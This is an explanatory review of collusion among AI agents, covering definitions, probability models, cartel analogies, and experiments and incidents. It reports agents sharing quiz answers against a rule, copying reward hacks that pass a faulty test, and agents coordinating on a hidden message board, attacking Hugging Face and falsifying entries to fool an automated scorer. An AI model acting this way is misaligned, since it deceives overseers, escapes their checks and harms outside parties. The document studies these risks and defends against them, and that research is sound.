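Published definitions of AI collusion differ over secrecy, intent and whether the agents must interact. Hammond and colleagues use the broadest one, any unwanted cooperation between AI systems. In *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems*, Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues formally define collusion for learning agents that each see only part of their environment. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026) compare this definition with others and note that it requires neither secrecy nor intent. Agents collude under this definition if they benefit jointly at a victim's expense.

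Other definitions focus on the agents' assigned work. *Colosseum* (2026) treats collusion as a coalition of agents pursuing a second objective alongside the one they were given. It measures the damage by regret, which is roughly how far the result falls short of the best the agents could have achieved. *Mitigating collusive self-preference by redaction and paraphrasing* defines collusion as an agent failing to keep to its role because it interacted with other agents. This definition doesn't require a victim, but it excludes two reviewers that approve the same flawed program without ever interacting.

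Researchers also disagree about how much the agents must learn from each other. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) separates explicit collusion, which uses messages, from tacit collusion, which needs only observed actions. If the agents decide once and at the same moment, they have no actions to observe. Hammond and colleagues point out that two systems' choices can become correlated only if information reaches both, but that this information can come from a common cause. Two copies of a model have such a cause in their shared training, so their choices can be correlated without messages or observed actions.

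A working definition combines parts of these. Agents collude against an overseer when they jointly defeat a check that each was supposed to respect, and each acts partly because of what it expects the others to do. The condition about expectations excludes agents that simply make the same mistake.

Collusion under this definition can be legal, as tacit collusion among human firms often is. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) attributes the law's tolerance to an assumption that tacit collusion is difficult and unstable when firms act independently, and argues that the assumption doesn't hold for AI agents. The pricing experiments support that claim much better for markets with two sellers than for markets with more sellers or unequal ones.

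### How many agents have to take part

The effect of adding agents depends on how many must take part for the collusion to succeed. Suppose ten reviewers check a program, and the company uses it only if all ten approve. If each reviewer approves a bad program with probability 0.9, and they decide independently, all ten approve it with probability 0.9^10, or about 0.35. If their choices are perfectly correlated, the probability is 0.9.

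In other cases one partner is enough. An agent that needs forbidden information might need only one other agent willing to share it. If each of h possible partners is willing with probability p, and they decide independently, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^h. In Tan and colleagues' wiki game, for example, one matching page is enough, so more copies make a match more likely.

| Number of agents asked | All must go along (p = 0.9), independent | All must go along, perfectly correlated | One is enough (p = 0.1), independent | One is enough, perfectly correlated |
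| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.10 |

Correlation between the agents therefore helps colluders when everyone must go along, but hurts them when one partner is enough. If the first copy refuses and the other 49 would decide the same way, asking them is pointless. Similarity can still help by raising p, because copies that look for each other in the same place are more likely to meet.

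A single report may also expose everyone involved. Human cartels face this problem because many competition authorities offer immunity to the first member that confesses. Idowu and colleagues cite a European truck cartel in which the manufacturer MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing the cartel. Other members received smaller reductions that depended on when and how much they cooperated.

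If each of n agents that know about the collusion independently reports it with probability r, it stays hidden with probability (1 − r)^n. The formula is the same as when every agent must take part, but n now includes agents whose help the colluders don't need. A report is also worse for the colluders than a refusal to take part, because it can get them retrained instead of just making the attempt fail.

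Reporting can reverse the effect of group size even when one partner is enough. Suppose each agent asked joins with probability 0.20, reports the request with probability 0.05 and otherwise does nothing. An attempt succeeds if at least one agent joins and none reports:

(1 − 0.05)^h − (1 − 0.05 − 0.20)^h

This gives a chance of success of 0.20 with one agent, 0.56 with seven, 0.36 with twenty and 0.08 with fifty. Without any reporting, success would be almost certain with fifty. But this protection depends on each agent deciding independently whether to report. If the fifty are copies that would all report or all stay silent, the chance that nobody reports is 0.95, not 0.08.

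These calculations treat each agent's willingness to take part as fixed. If everyone must take part, an agent that weighs the risk would also need enough confidence that the others will. As in the repeated dilemmas, it would need more confidence in the others when the group is larger, unless the agents' choices are correlated.

### Fruit pickers and supervisors

Workers also coordinate against the people who manage them. In *Social Preferences and the Response to Incentives* (2005), Oriana Bandiera, Iwan Barankay and Imran Rasul studied pickers on a British fruit farm. At first the farm paid them according to how their output compared with the group average, so each fast worker lowered everyone else's pay. When the farm switched to a fixed rate per kilogram, productivity rose by at least 50%.

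The pickers had been holding back, especially when they worked beside friends, but only when they could see one another. The effect disappeared on a crop whose plants hid them from one another. Simple kindness can't explain this, because a kind worker would hold back whether or not anyone was watching. The pickers could talk, so their coordination may not have been entirely tacit. They also didn't need everyone to take part, since one fast worker reduced the others' pay only slightly.

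Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986) analyzes collusion between a supervisor and a worker. In his model, an owner hires a supervisor who sometimes finds evidence about the worker. The supervisor can hide this evidence but can't forge it, and the worker may pay to have it hidden. The owner can prevent this by paying the supervisor at least as much for the evidence as the worker would pay to hide it.

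Tirole assumes that the supervisor and worker can make a secret deal and rely on each other to keep it. An AI reviewer and the agent it checks may have no way to pay each other, in which case the reviewer needs some other reason to stay silent, such as sharing the agent's aim or expecting the same favor when their roles are reversed. A company that assigns both jobs to copies of one model makes a shared aim more likely.

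### Whether designers can prevent it

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues that designers can readily prevent collusion, even among AI systems far more capable than people. His argument doesn't require any single system to be trustworthy. He considers systems that answer questions, with several proposing answers and others criticizing them. If the critics are diverse and the scheme needs all of them to stay silent, one honest criticism is enough to ruin it. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, which adapts the argument, lists conditions that help or disrupt collusion:

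| Helps collusion | Disrupts collusion |
| --- | --- |
| Few agents | Many agents |
| Works even if some refuse | Fails unless everyone takes part |
| Similar histories and objectives | Different histories, opposed objectives |
| Free communication | Limited channels |
| Repeated decisions, visible actions | Single decisions, little visibility |
| Everyone knows these circumstances | Agents lack this knowledge |

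Drexler adds that designers have ordinary reasons to choose the conditions on the right. Different systems produce a wider range of answers, and competing critics catch more errors. A fixed model that handles each problem separately also gives more stable results than one that carries its history from task to task.

The experiments support much of this list. Adding players reduced cooperation when one defector could spoil it, hiding one seller's prices weakened collusion between language models, and models from different developers often failed to agree on a signal. But the conditions depend on one another. Having many agents disrupts collusion only if it needs all of them or if some are likely to report it. Limiting agents to isolated single decisions prevents threats, but two copies of the same model can still make the same choice.

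Critics reply that highly capable systems could defeat such arrangements by predicting one another. If twenty systems would all be better off cooperating, each could work out how the others reason, then cooperate with those likely to do the same. They wouldn't need a shared history or similar goals, only an outcome they all prefer to the one the designer wants. Drexler's defenders answer that this argument assumes the systems would all be better off cooperating, when some could have opposed objectives and a system might gain more by exposing the others.

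The disagreement is largely about whether prediction can replace shared experience. Current models predict their copies well on simple matching questions but poorly when they have to agree on what a signal means, even when they know they are playing with a copy. This supports Drexler's view for now, but it is weak evidence about much more capable systems.

His argument also depends on how a system is designed. He makes a strong case that designers could build systems in which collusion is very difficult, but many current deployments don't follow that design. Tan and colleagues note that companies now run hundreds or thousands of copies of one model at once. These copies have similar histories and may share files.

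Many proposals for making AI safe assume that AI systems won't cooperate with each other. In debate, for example, two systems argue opposite sides so that a human judge can spot the errors. Other proposals use one model to check another's work or to search for inputs that make it misbehave. Hammond and colleagues are concerned that if the systems learned to collude without anyone noticing, these methods could fail while appearing to work. They acknowledge that most of the research on collusion is speculative or uses simple settings, and call for tests of which safety methods are most vulnerable.

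### The same mistake without a plan

Two models can defeat a check without cooperating, just by making the same mistake. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures how much models' mistakes overlap after allowing for chance. A similarity score of 0 means no more agreement than chance. Two independent models that each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly are both right 81% of the time and both wrong 1% of the time, so they agree on 82%. If two models with the same accuracy agree on 90% instead, their score is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

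Goel and colleagues' full measure also accounts for how confident the models are and which wrong answer they choose. They applied it to 130 models, comparing each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes were. The researchers suggest that overseers may rely more on AI checkers just as those checkers develop the same blind spots.

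They also found that models grade similar models too generously. A large Qwen model judged that a small Qwen model had answered 71% of questions correctly and a Llama model 67%. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the small Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. Across nine judges, the preference for similar models remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. These results are correlations from multiple-choice tests of models available by early 2025, so they don't establish that similarity caused the generous grades or that the trend has continued.

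Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, examined how often two models both accept the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, this happens at a rate of:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

For example, suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other 5%. If their errors are independent, both models accept 0.5% of false claims. A correlation of 0.3 raises this to about 2.5%, five times as many, although neither model has become less accurate. The highest possible rate is 5%, which occurs when the first model accepts every false claim that the second accepts.

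Using models from different developers helped little in this study. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models from five families, using simple classifiers to read each model's judgment from its internal activity. With one kind of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but both models still accepted 8.9% of false claims, compared with 9.8% for pairs from one family. With another kind, mixed pairs did slightly worse, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%. The models' individual error rates mattered more than their families.

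This is consistent with the advantage of diversity in coordination games. Models from different families can share a factual mistake because they learned from similar material, yet still choose different page titles or signals. Diversity may therefore disrupt deliberate coordination more than it reduces shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues also had the models judge fixed claims, and note that errors may be more correlated when one model judges another's output.

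### Telling the causes apart

Suppose two AI reviewers approve the same flawed program. The company suffers the same harm whatever the reason, but only one of the explanations below involves coordination:

| | Why both reviewers approve | Would a reviewer change its answer if it expected the other to reject? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correlated failure | Neither detects the flaw | No |
| Parallel choice | Each detects it but approves for reasons unrelated to the other | No |
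| Strategic coordination | Each detects it and approves because it expects the other to | Yes |

Parallel choice could come from training that made both reviewers reluctant to criticize other agents' work. It is more worrying than a shared mistake because the reviewers withhold something they have detected. But neither reviewer's choice depends on what it expects the other to do, so the same thing would happen with only one reviewer.

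The rate of joint approval isn't enough to tell these explanations apart. If ten reviewers each approve 90% of flawed programs and decide independently, all ten will approve the same flawed program about 35% of the time. A joint rate of 90% would show that their decisions are correlated, but the cause could be a shared blind spot, reluctance to object or expectation about one another.

Researchers can test whether a reviewer takes other reviewers into account by giving it the same program several times, telling it that it is working alone, that an unfamiliar model will also check the program, or that a copy of itself will. If its answers depend on who else is checking, that alone doesn't prove collusion, because a reviewer might also become careless when it expects someone else to catch the flaw. Asking it directly whether the program has a flaw would help show whether it missed the problem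 or chose not to report it, provided that it answers honestly.

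## What agents working side by side have done

Tan and colleagues used a wiki quiz to count how often agents break a rule together, which is easier than finding out why they do it. The instructions forbade copies of a model to help each other at all, and the copies could read each other's notes only by guessing a page's exact title.

### A quiz with a rule against sharing

Each of the four questions asked what share of workers in a US state had construction jobs. The researchers made up the answers, so no copy could know them from training. Each copy had private notes with two of the four answers, and in each round half of the copies had the answer and half needed it. Every copy could add text to one wiki page and then read one page before answering.

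The prompt called the quiz an individual evaluation and banned sharing answers with other agents or using theirs. It said that anyone taking the quiz could edit the wiki, but did not say that the other agents were copies of the same model.

A copy that needed an answer had one chance to collude per round. Tan and colleagues define the collusion rate as the share of these chances in which the copy answered correctly after reading the answer in another copy's note. Four copies have eight chances in a game, so if they colluded on two of them, the rate would be 25%. The share of games with any collusion would be a poor measure because larger groups have more chances to collude. For Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, that share was already 99% with 16 copies.

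| Collusion rate | 2 copies | 4 copies | 16 copies | 64 copies | 128 copies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 27B | 34% | 52% | 73% | 89% | 93% |
| Qwen3-8B | 21% | 37% | 58% | 78% | 87% |
| Qwen3-4B | 24% | 28% | 38% | 44% | 46% |
| Qwen3-14B | 7% | 10% | 22% | 37% | 42% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0% | 2% | 3% | 12% | 13% |
| Average | 17% | 26% | 39% | 52% | 56% |

Adding players made coordination easier here, unlike in most of the markets, because a copy needs only one matching page. Copies often chose the same title without any contact. About half of Qwen3-8B's titles repeated the question's wording after the name of the state.

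The models differed mainly in how often a copy that had the answer posted it. Qwen3-32B did so in 3% to 7% of rounds, Qwen3-14B in 40% to 46%, and the two smaller Qwen models in 86% to 96%. Qwen3-4B posted often, but its copies also filled the wiki with guesses. With 16 copies, they gave another copy's wrong number as their answer in 22% of the cases where they could have.

### Why pairs predict groups of up to 16

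Tan and colleagues could predict the rate in a group of 16 from games with only two copies. The calculation uses the formula for finding at least one willing partner, but allows for some titles being more popular than others.

Suppose 80% of the copies that need an answer look under a popular title, where each copy that has the answer posts it with probability 0.4. The other 20% look under titles that no copy uses. If half the copies in a group have the answer, the collusion rate is 0.8 × 0.4 = 32% in a pair and 0.8 × (1 − 0.6²) = 51% in a group of four. It rises to 70% with eight copies and 79% with 16, but it can't exceed 80%.

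The actual prediction also uses how often copies in the pairs post guesses and how often they use an answer they find. For groups of 4, 8 and 16 copies of the five models, it missed the measured rate by a median of 1 to 2 points. The largest miss was 9 points across all 50 groups of up to 16 copies that the researchers checked, including other models and mixtures of models.

The prediction assumes that copies act independently and behave in a group as they do in a pair. Its accuracy suggests that copies in small groups hardly react to each other. These groups collude more than pairs do because there are more notes to find.

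### What copies learn from a crowded page

In larger groups the prediction was usually too low. With 128 copies, the predicted collusion rate was 79% for Gemma 3 27B and 75% for Qwen3-8B, but the actual rates were 93% and 87%. Both models seem to have reacted, in different ways, to what other copies had visibly done before.

Gemma copies posted their answers more often after reading a page with many notes. Among copies that needed the answer in the first round and had one to share in the second, 38% posted it after reading a page with 16 to 31 notes, and 68% did after reading one with 32 to 63.

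To test whether the page itself caused this, Tan and colleagues put real pages from 64-copy games into games with only two copies. Posting in the two-copy games rose from 20% to 63%, close to the 67% in the 64-copy games.

These copies might have posted in return for the answer they got from the crowded page. The researchers tested this by changing the state named in the planted notes, so that the notes no longer helped the reader. Posting rose to 65%, compared with 42% when the notes contained the needed answer and 19% when the researchers planted nothing. Gemma apparently treated other copies' notes as a sign that posting was normal. Posting fell to 13% when the researchers wrote the same answers as bare numbers.

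Some copies of Qwen3-8B stopped using the wiki and just guessed, and were more likely to do so if an earlier page had shown them only their own notes. In pairs, 23 of the 72 copies with that experience gave up, compared with none of the 28 that had seen another copy's note. Larger groups leave few pages without another copy's notes, so the share that gave up fell from 23% in pairs to 1% with 128 copies. Allowing for this raises the prediction for 128 copies to 86%, almost exactly the measured rate.

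Seeing others break the rule doesn't always encourage a copy to do the same. Qwen3-14B posted less in larger groups, and the researchers don't know why. Their explanations for large groups are less certain than the rates they measured, because they found the explanation for Qwen3-8B only after the prediction had failed, and only five of their 14 preregistered tests fully succeeded.

### Telling copies about each other

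In groups of four, Gemma's collusion rate was 52% with the standard prompt, which didn't say who the other players were. It was 61% when the prompt mentioned that other instances of the same agent were taking the quiz, and 79% when it called them "copies of you" with the same weights and instructions.

The copies put over 90% of their first notes under the same title, whichever way the others were described. Calling the others "copies of you" therefore changed how willing they were to post but not where they posted. This is some evidence that a model can act on its similarity to its partners.

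The extra effect of "copies of you" shrank in larger groups and was small with 16 or more copies. Its effect on posting fell from 21 points to 5 when the researchers told groups of four that there were 64 copies, possibly because a copy sees less need to post its own answer if 63 others might do it.

### The rule and the models' ability

Tan and colleagues ran 14 models in groups of 16, with and without the rule. The table shows eight of them in order of score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and short reasoning. The Qwen3-8B result with the rule comes from a second run, so it differs slightly from the one above.

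| Model | MMLU-Pro score | Collusion rate with the rule | Same measure without the rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.1 | 62% | 78% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.8 | 73% | 62% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 74.8 | 32% | 27% |
| Qwen3-235B | 76.2 | 21% | 46% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 83.7 | 30% | 36% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 84.9 | 7% | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 88.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.1 | 0% | 55% |

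Removing the ban on sharing raised the sharing rate in eight of the 14 models, lowered it in two (Gemma and gpt-oss-120B) and made no clear difference in four. The ban may have given those two the idea of sharing, but the researchers didn't test this.

More capable models did not collude more. With the rule, the collusion rate fell as test scores rose, but this trend depended on the four Claude models, which hardly colluded. Without the rule, there was no clear trend. A copy only has to post an answer under an obvious title, which takes little reasoning, so this result may not carry over to plans that are harder to coordinate.

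A low rate of sharing can mean different things. Copies of Claude Opus 4.6 never shared with the rule in place. Without it, they settled on the same title, posted every answer they had and used another copy's answer in 55% of the chances they had. Nothing forbade this, so the 55% measures their ability to coordinate rather than their willingness to break rules. Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely used the wiki with or without the rule, so its rates of zero are little evidence of whether its copies could have found each other.

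In pairs of Opus 4.6, the ban on sharing answers accounted for most of the rule's effect. The copies still posted no answers when that was the only ban. When they were banned only from using other agents' answers, they posted 57% of their own but used another copy's in only 5% of the cases where they could have.

### Mixing two models

Copies of different models often choose different titles when trying to find each other. Qwen3-8B most often chose a title ending in "construction occupation share", which made up 51% of its first choices and which Gemma never used. Gemma most often chose one ending in "Construction Employment Share", which made up 76% of its choices and 3% of Qwen's.

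Two Qwen copies picked the same title with probability 0.30, two Gemma copies with probability 0.64, and one of each with probability 0.054. In a large group with equal numbers of each, two copies drawn at random are both Qwen a quarter of the time, both Gemma a quarter of the time, and one of each half the time. They match with probability:

0.25 × 0.30 + 0.25 × 0.64 + 0.5 × 0.054 = 0.26

The average for the two single-model groups is (0.30 + 0.64)/2 = 0.47, so mixing the models cuts matching almost in half. If x is the share of Gemma copies, the general formula for the shortfall is:

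x(1 − x)(0.30 + 0.64 − 2 × 0.054)

With an even mix, this comes to 0.21. The shortfall can't be negative for any two models, because the last bracket equals the sum of the squared differences between their title frequencies. It is zero only if each title's frequency is the same in both models.

The collusion rate fell much less than the matching rate, particularly in larger groups:

| Even mix of Qwen3-8B and Gemma | Collusion rate | Average of the two single-model groups |
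| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 copies | 30% | 45% |
| 8 copies | 45% | 56% |
| 16 copies | 60% | 66% |

One matching answer is enough, and in a mixed group of 16 a copy can still find one from another copy of the same model. Each model's copies behaved much as they would in a smaller group without the other model. When four Qwen and four Gemma copies played together, the Qwen copies colluded in 40% of their chances, compared with 37% in a group of only four Qwen copies. The figures for Gemma were 50% and 52%.

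A group of 16 agents split evenly between two models still colluded slightly more than a group of 16 Qwen copies. So replacing half of a group with another model doesn't guarantee less collusion, because the new model may share more readily.

Models from different developers don't always favor different titles, either. Qwen3-32B matched Gemma's titles with probability 0.45 and its own copies' titles with probability 0.36, but it posted so rarely that these estimates are rough.

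### Agents that didn't know they had partners

Agents can also use each other's work without any sign that others exist. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave groups of four agents short arithmetic tasks and a place to save intermediate results. The prompt described this store as part of the agent's own workspace, but all four agents shared it.

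Two of the agents needed each other's results to complete their tasks. In one run, the first had to add up the digits of 659838, which gives 39, and the second the digits of 861298, which gives 34. Both then had to report the product, 1,326, but neither had the other's number. An agent could succeed only if its partner saved a result in the store and the agent looked there afterwards.

The researchers built two independent versions of the experiment. In one test, both agents answered correctly in 49 of 50 runs with the first version and 47 of 50 with the second. No pair succeeded when each agent had a private store.

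This coordination depended on an ordinary instruction to check the workspace again before submitting. Without that instruction, runs in which any GPT-6 Astra agent read another's entry fell from 50 of 50 to 1 of 50 in both versions. The agents still looked in the store at the start, but they no longer checked it again after their partner had written something.

No rule forbade any of this. The entries didn't show who had written them, so an agent may well have mistaken its partner's result for its own earlier work. Shared results can therefore look like cooperation even when no agent expects anything of another.

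### Cheating that spreads

Agents may also copy a forbidden method from each other when they don't need each other's help. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with programming problems. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. In these problems, one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. An agent could pass only by writing code to fit the faulty test, which the instructions forbade. It could instead stop and report the problem.

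When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the team instructions saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When agents working alone were given the same sentence, they cheated in 30 of 68 cases.

Among agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In a more controlled test, Vaid planted records with different numbers of accepted cheats. One accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% in GPT-5.6 Luna and from 9% to 86% in GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

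Rejecting the cheat reduced copying but did not stop it. When the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. The record still showed them code that passed the test.

Warnings from honest agents worked well before the system had accepted a cheat and poorly afterwards. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the record contained no verdict on the cheat, and 82% cheated when it showed that the cheat had been accepted.

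Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbors. One planted agent cheated in every round, and the record showed no verdicts. The share of cheaters grew from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

Cheating didn't always carry over to new problems. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. In a separate experiment, agents that had seen an accepted cheat and continued in the same conversation cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had seen an empty record. A fresh agent that received only the first agent's notes cheated 39% of the time.

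This looks more like imitation than coordination, because an agent that cheats gets its passing score whether or not its teammates cheat too. Agents also copied a cheat that didn't come from a teammate. When Vaid presented the accepted cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents copied it, compared with all 84 when it came from a teammate.

Imitation among the human sellers in Oechssler and colleagues' markets helped the buyers, but imitation among the agents in Vaid's experiments worked against the people who had set the rule. However, most of the agents ran on the same model, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

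### The message boards of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation with tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. Many received tasks that were unintentionally impossible. While looking for ways to cheat, some noticed traces of other agents in an internal service they all used, and one set up a message board there.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the incident for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. They found that over 50 agents joined the board within hours. About 1,200 eventually used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Because there were so many records, the investigators relied heavily on AI to analyze them, and they warn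 that the AI was often unreliable.

Only the beginning of this coordination could have been tacit, when agents with similar training and similar problems looked in the same place and found each other's traces. After that, they talked to each other to ask for help, divide up work and settle disputes over shared tools. One agent sent roughly a tenth of all the work assignments while it was active.

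A second case became public in September. Von Arx, Byrd and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, reported that OpenAI agents had been leaving messages on a public wiki. Fortune (2026) describes it as a largely dormant programming site that the agents used for about two months. The agents were allowed to read the internet but not to write on it. According to Tan and colleagues, the wiki contained about 17,000 edits by agents, who mostly shared information that helped with their tasks.

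Two days after its first story, Fortune (2026) reported that the researchers had found more meeting places. The researchers believe these agents were separate from the ones that attacked Hugging Face.

Nobody has yet explained how the agents all came to use the same wiki. They may have chosen it independently, as copies did with page titles in the quiz, or some may have followed traces that others had left. The wiki had a directory of pages, so once there, the agents could find each other much more easily than in the quiz.

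This small tacit step can matter a great deal because agents that find a place to write to each other get the same advantage that chat gave human sellers. They need to coordinate tacitly only once, to find that place.

### Helping each other and plotting together

The quiz shows that copies will help each other with a task even when a rule forbids it. This is a weaker form of coordination than a shared plan to escape an overseer's control. A copy gained nothing from posting its own answer, and returning favors didn't explain Gemma's behavior, so these copies may have helped simply because training teaches models to be helpful.

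The agents did seem to expect others to read what they wrote. In games with 64 Gemma copies, a typical page from the first round contained 20 answers and 30 requests for information. But their only goal in the quiz was to answer correctly, so the results can't show whether they would have worked together to weaken oversight when that didn't help with the quiz.

In the Hugging Face incident, the agents believed that an automated scorer would check how they had solved their tasks, and hundreds of them worked together on ways to fool it. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contained falsified entries, all small in scale.

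This fits the working definition of collusion against an overseer, because the scorer was a check and the agents relied on each other to defeat it. The collusion was explicit, however, because they planned it in messages.

The agents' purpose also seems to have been narrow. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. In the cases the investigators saw, agents who wrote about falsifying records wanted to deceive the scorer, not people. The agents' written reasoning is weak evidence of their motives, but their actions fit this account.

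The agents recognized that the attack was outside their task and unethical but joined anyway, partly out of a general inclination to help their peers. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board before the attack took part in it. Cotra, one of the investigators, calls the incident "a major warning shot" in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Planned Obsolescence). The investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse under other circumstances.

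## What overseers can do

The agents that attacked Hugging Face could organize only after finding a service they all used. Overseers can try to close such channels in advance, or watch for collusion and penalize it. Reid and colleagues point out that overseers' options depend on who controls the agents. A company can change every agent it runs, but organizations that share a platform have to agree on rules first, and nobody has authority over all the agents on the open internet.

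### Different models and algorithms

Using different models makes it harder for agents to predict each other. In *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 20 language models from 19 developers bid in simulated auctions, each under three different sets of instructions. They removed the part of each bid that known features of the auction could explain. The remainder was slightly correlated between agents running the same model (0.053), even though their instructions differed, and uncorrelated between agents running different models (0.0001).

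However, mixing models doesn't always disrupt collusion. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had pairs of language models run competing firms and scored their collusion from 0 to 4. Pairs from different developers averaged 3.2, and pairs of the same model 3.0. In Keppo and colleagues' markets, differences in patience or information lowered prices much more than a difference in model size did.

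The firms in the *Institutional AI* experiment could see 30 rounds of market history, which probably explains why mixing models didn't help. Mixing removes the shared inclinations that let copies of a model match on a first attempt, as they did with page titles in the wiki quiz, but agents can still learn about each other through repeated play. Overseers also have to test and maintain several models, some of which may be more willing to break rules.

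### What the agents can see

Agents that can't see each other's actions can't answer a signal or punish a defection. Competition authorities already use this principle. Idowu and colleagues describe how the European Commission made container shipping companies stop announcing non-binding price increases. Sealed bids also help, because a cartel member can undercut the others before they can respond.

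Limiting information may reduce collusion among pricing algorithms too. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) finds that when sellers change their prices at different times, collusion depends strongly on which information their algorithms use.

Limiting what agents can observe about each other has drawbacks. Hiding prices from sellers may also hide them from customers, and agents working on a shared task may need each other's results. The limits also do little to prevent coordination among copies of a model, which can make matching choices without observing each other.

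### How many agents take part

Adding agents makes collusion harder when it needs all of them, but easier when one willing partner is enough. A company can therefore let any single reviewer block a program, while limiting how many agents can pass on restricted information.

A newcomer can also disrupt an arrangement it had no part in. In France, three mobile phone operators avoided offering low-cost brands until a fourth, Free Mobile, entered the market in 2012, according to Idowu and colleagues. All three then launched one. A platform could similarly add new agents or reshuffle existing ones. It would have to keep doing so, because the Q-learning agents that lost most of their profit gain with new partners recovered much of it as they continued learning.

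### Rules and human decisions

Telling agents not to collude takes almost no effort, but how well it works varies widely by model. The instruction stopped copies of Claude Opus 4.6 from sharing quiz answers, while several other models shared them anyway.

Telling agents not to collude can also backfire. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* reports tests on pairs of sellers run by a small DeepSeek reasoning model, in a market with a competitive price of 1.47. When the prompt only told the sellers to maximize profit, they charged 1.67 on average and the index of collusion, calculated from profits, was 0.44. When it also told them to avoid collusion, the index fell to 0.19, but the average price rose to 1.90. The index fell because the sellers set prices less sensibly and earned less. Similar instructions worked better with GPT-5.4.

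A person with the final say can reject a decision that every agent supports, but agents may make too many decisions for people to check. Suppose a company's agents make 10,000 decisions a day and a careful check takes two minutes. Checking them all would take 333 hours. Checking a random 1% would take just over three hours, but if agents colluded on 20 decisions, there would be an 82% chance (0.99²⁰) that none of the 20 was checked.

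Human overseers can save their time for decisions that are hard to reverse. Idowu and colleagues recommend that overseers also keep the power to suspend agents immediately. An overseer who sees only a summary written by the agents provides little independent check on them.

### Looking for collusion in the results

Competition authorities use statistical screens to choose which markets to investigate. A screen might flag prices that barely vary, bidders that seem to take turns winning, or power companies that hold back output at the same time.

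*Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) proposes comparing observed prices with simulated competitive and collusive prices using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. For example, if 90% of competitive prices but only 30% of observed prices are below 1.60, the gap at that point is 60 percentage points. The simulation requires accurate information about demand and costs, which an outsider often doesn't have.

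A different test, by Jason Hartline and co-authors, uses one seller's records. Xu and colleagues explain that a seller passes if it could not have earned more by consistently replacing one of its prices with another. In Werner's two-firm market, a seller that always charged 4 while its rival did the same would fail, because replacing every 4 with a 3 would have earned it 180 per round instead of 120. It would fail even if it had never discovered the lower price.

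None of these tests can prove that sellers coordinated. Two sellers may raise their prices together because their costs rose, and two copies of a model may do so because they react to the same news in the same way. Xu and colleagues examined 24 days of auctions on the Ethereum blockchain, with 77,684 bids from 39 bidders. Even bidders they treated as honest often moved together. To keep false alarms at 5%, a screen could flag only pairs whose correlation exceeded a cutoff between 0.50 and 0.81. More data wouldn't lower the cutoff, because the honest bidders' correlation isn't an accident of a small sample. The correlation of 0.053 between copies in the simulated auctions would be far too weak to flag.

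Xu and colleagues suggest counting independent decision-makers instead of trying to prove collusion. The usual measure of concentration is the sum of squared market shares. Four equal bidders score 4 × 0.25² = 0.25, but if one operator controls two of them, the score is 0.5² + 2 × 0.25² = 0.375. Xu and colleagues traced 40 Ethereum bidding identities to 23 operators, and grouping the identities by operator more than tripled the score. An overseer could apply the same idea to AI reviewers by not counting ten copies of a model as ten independent opinions.

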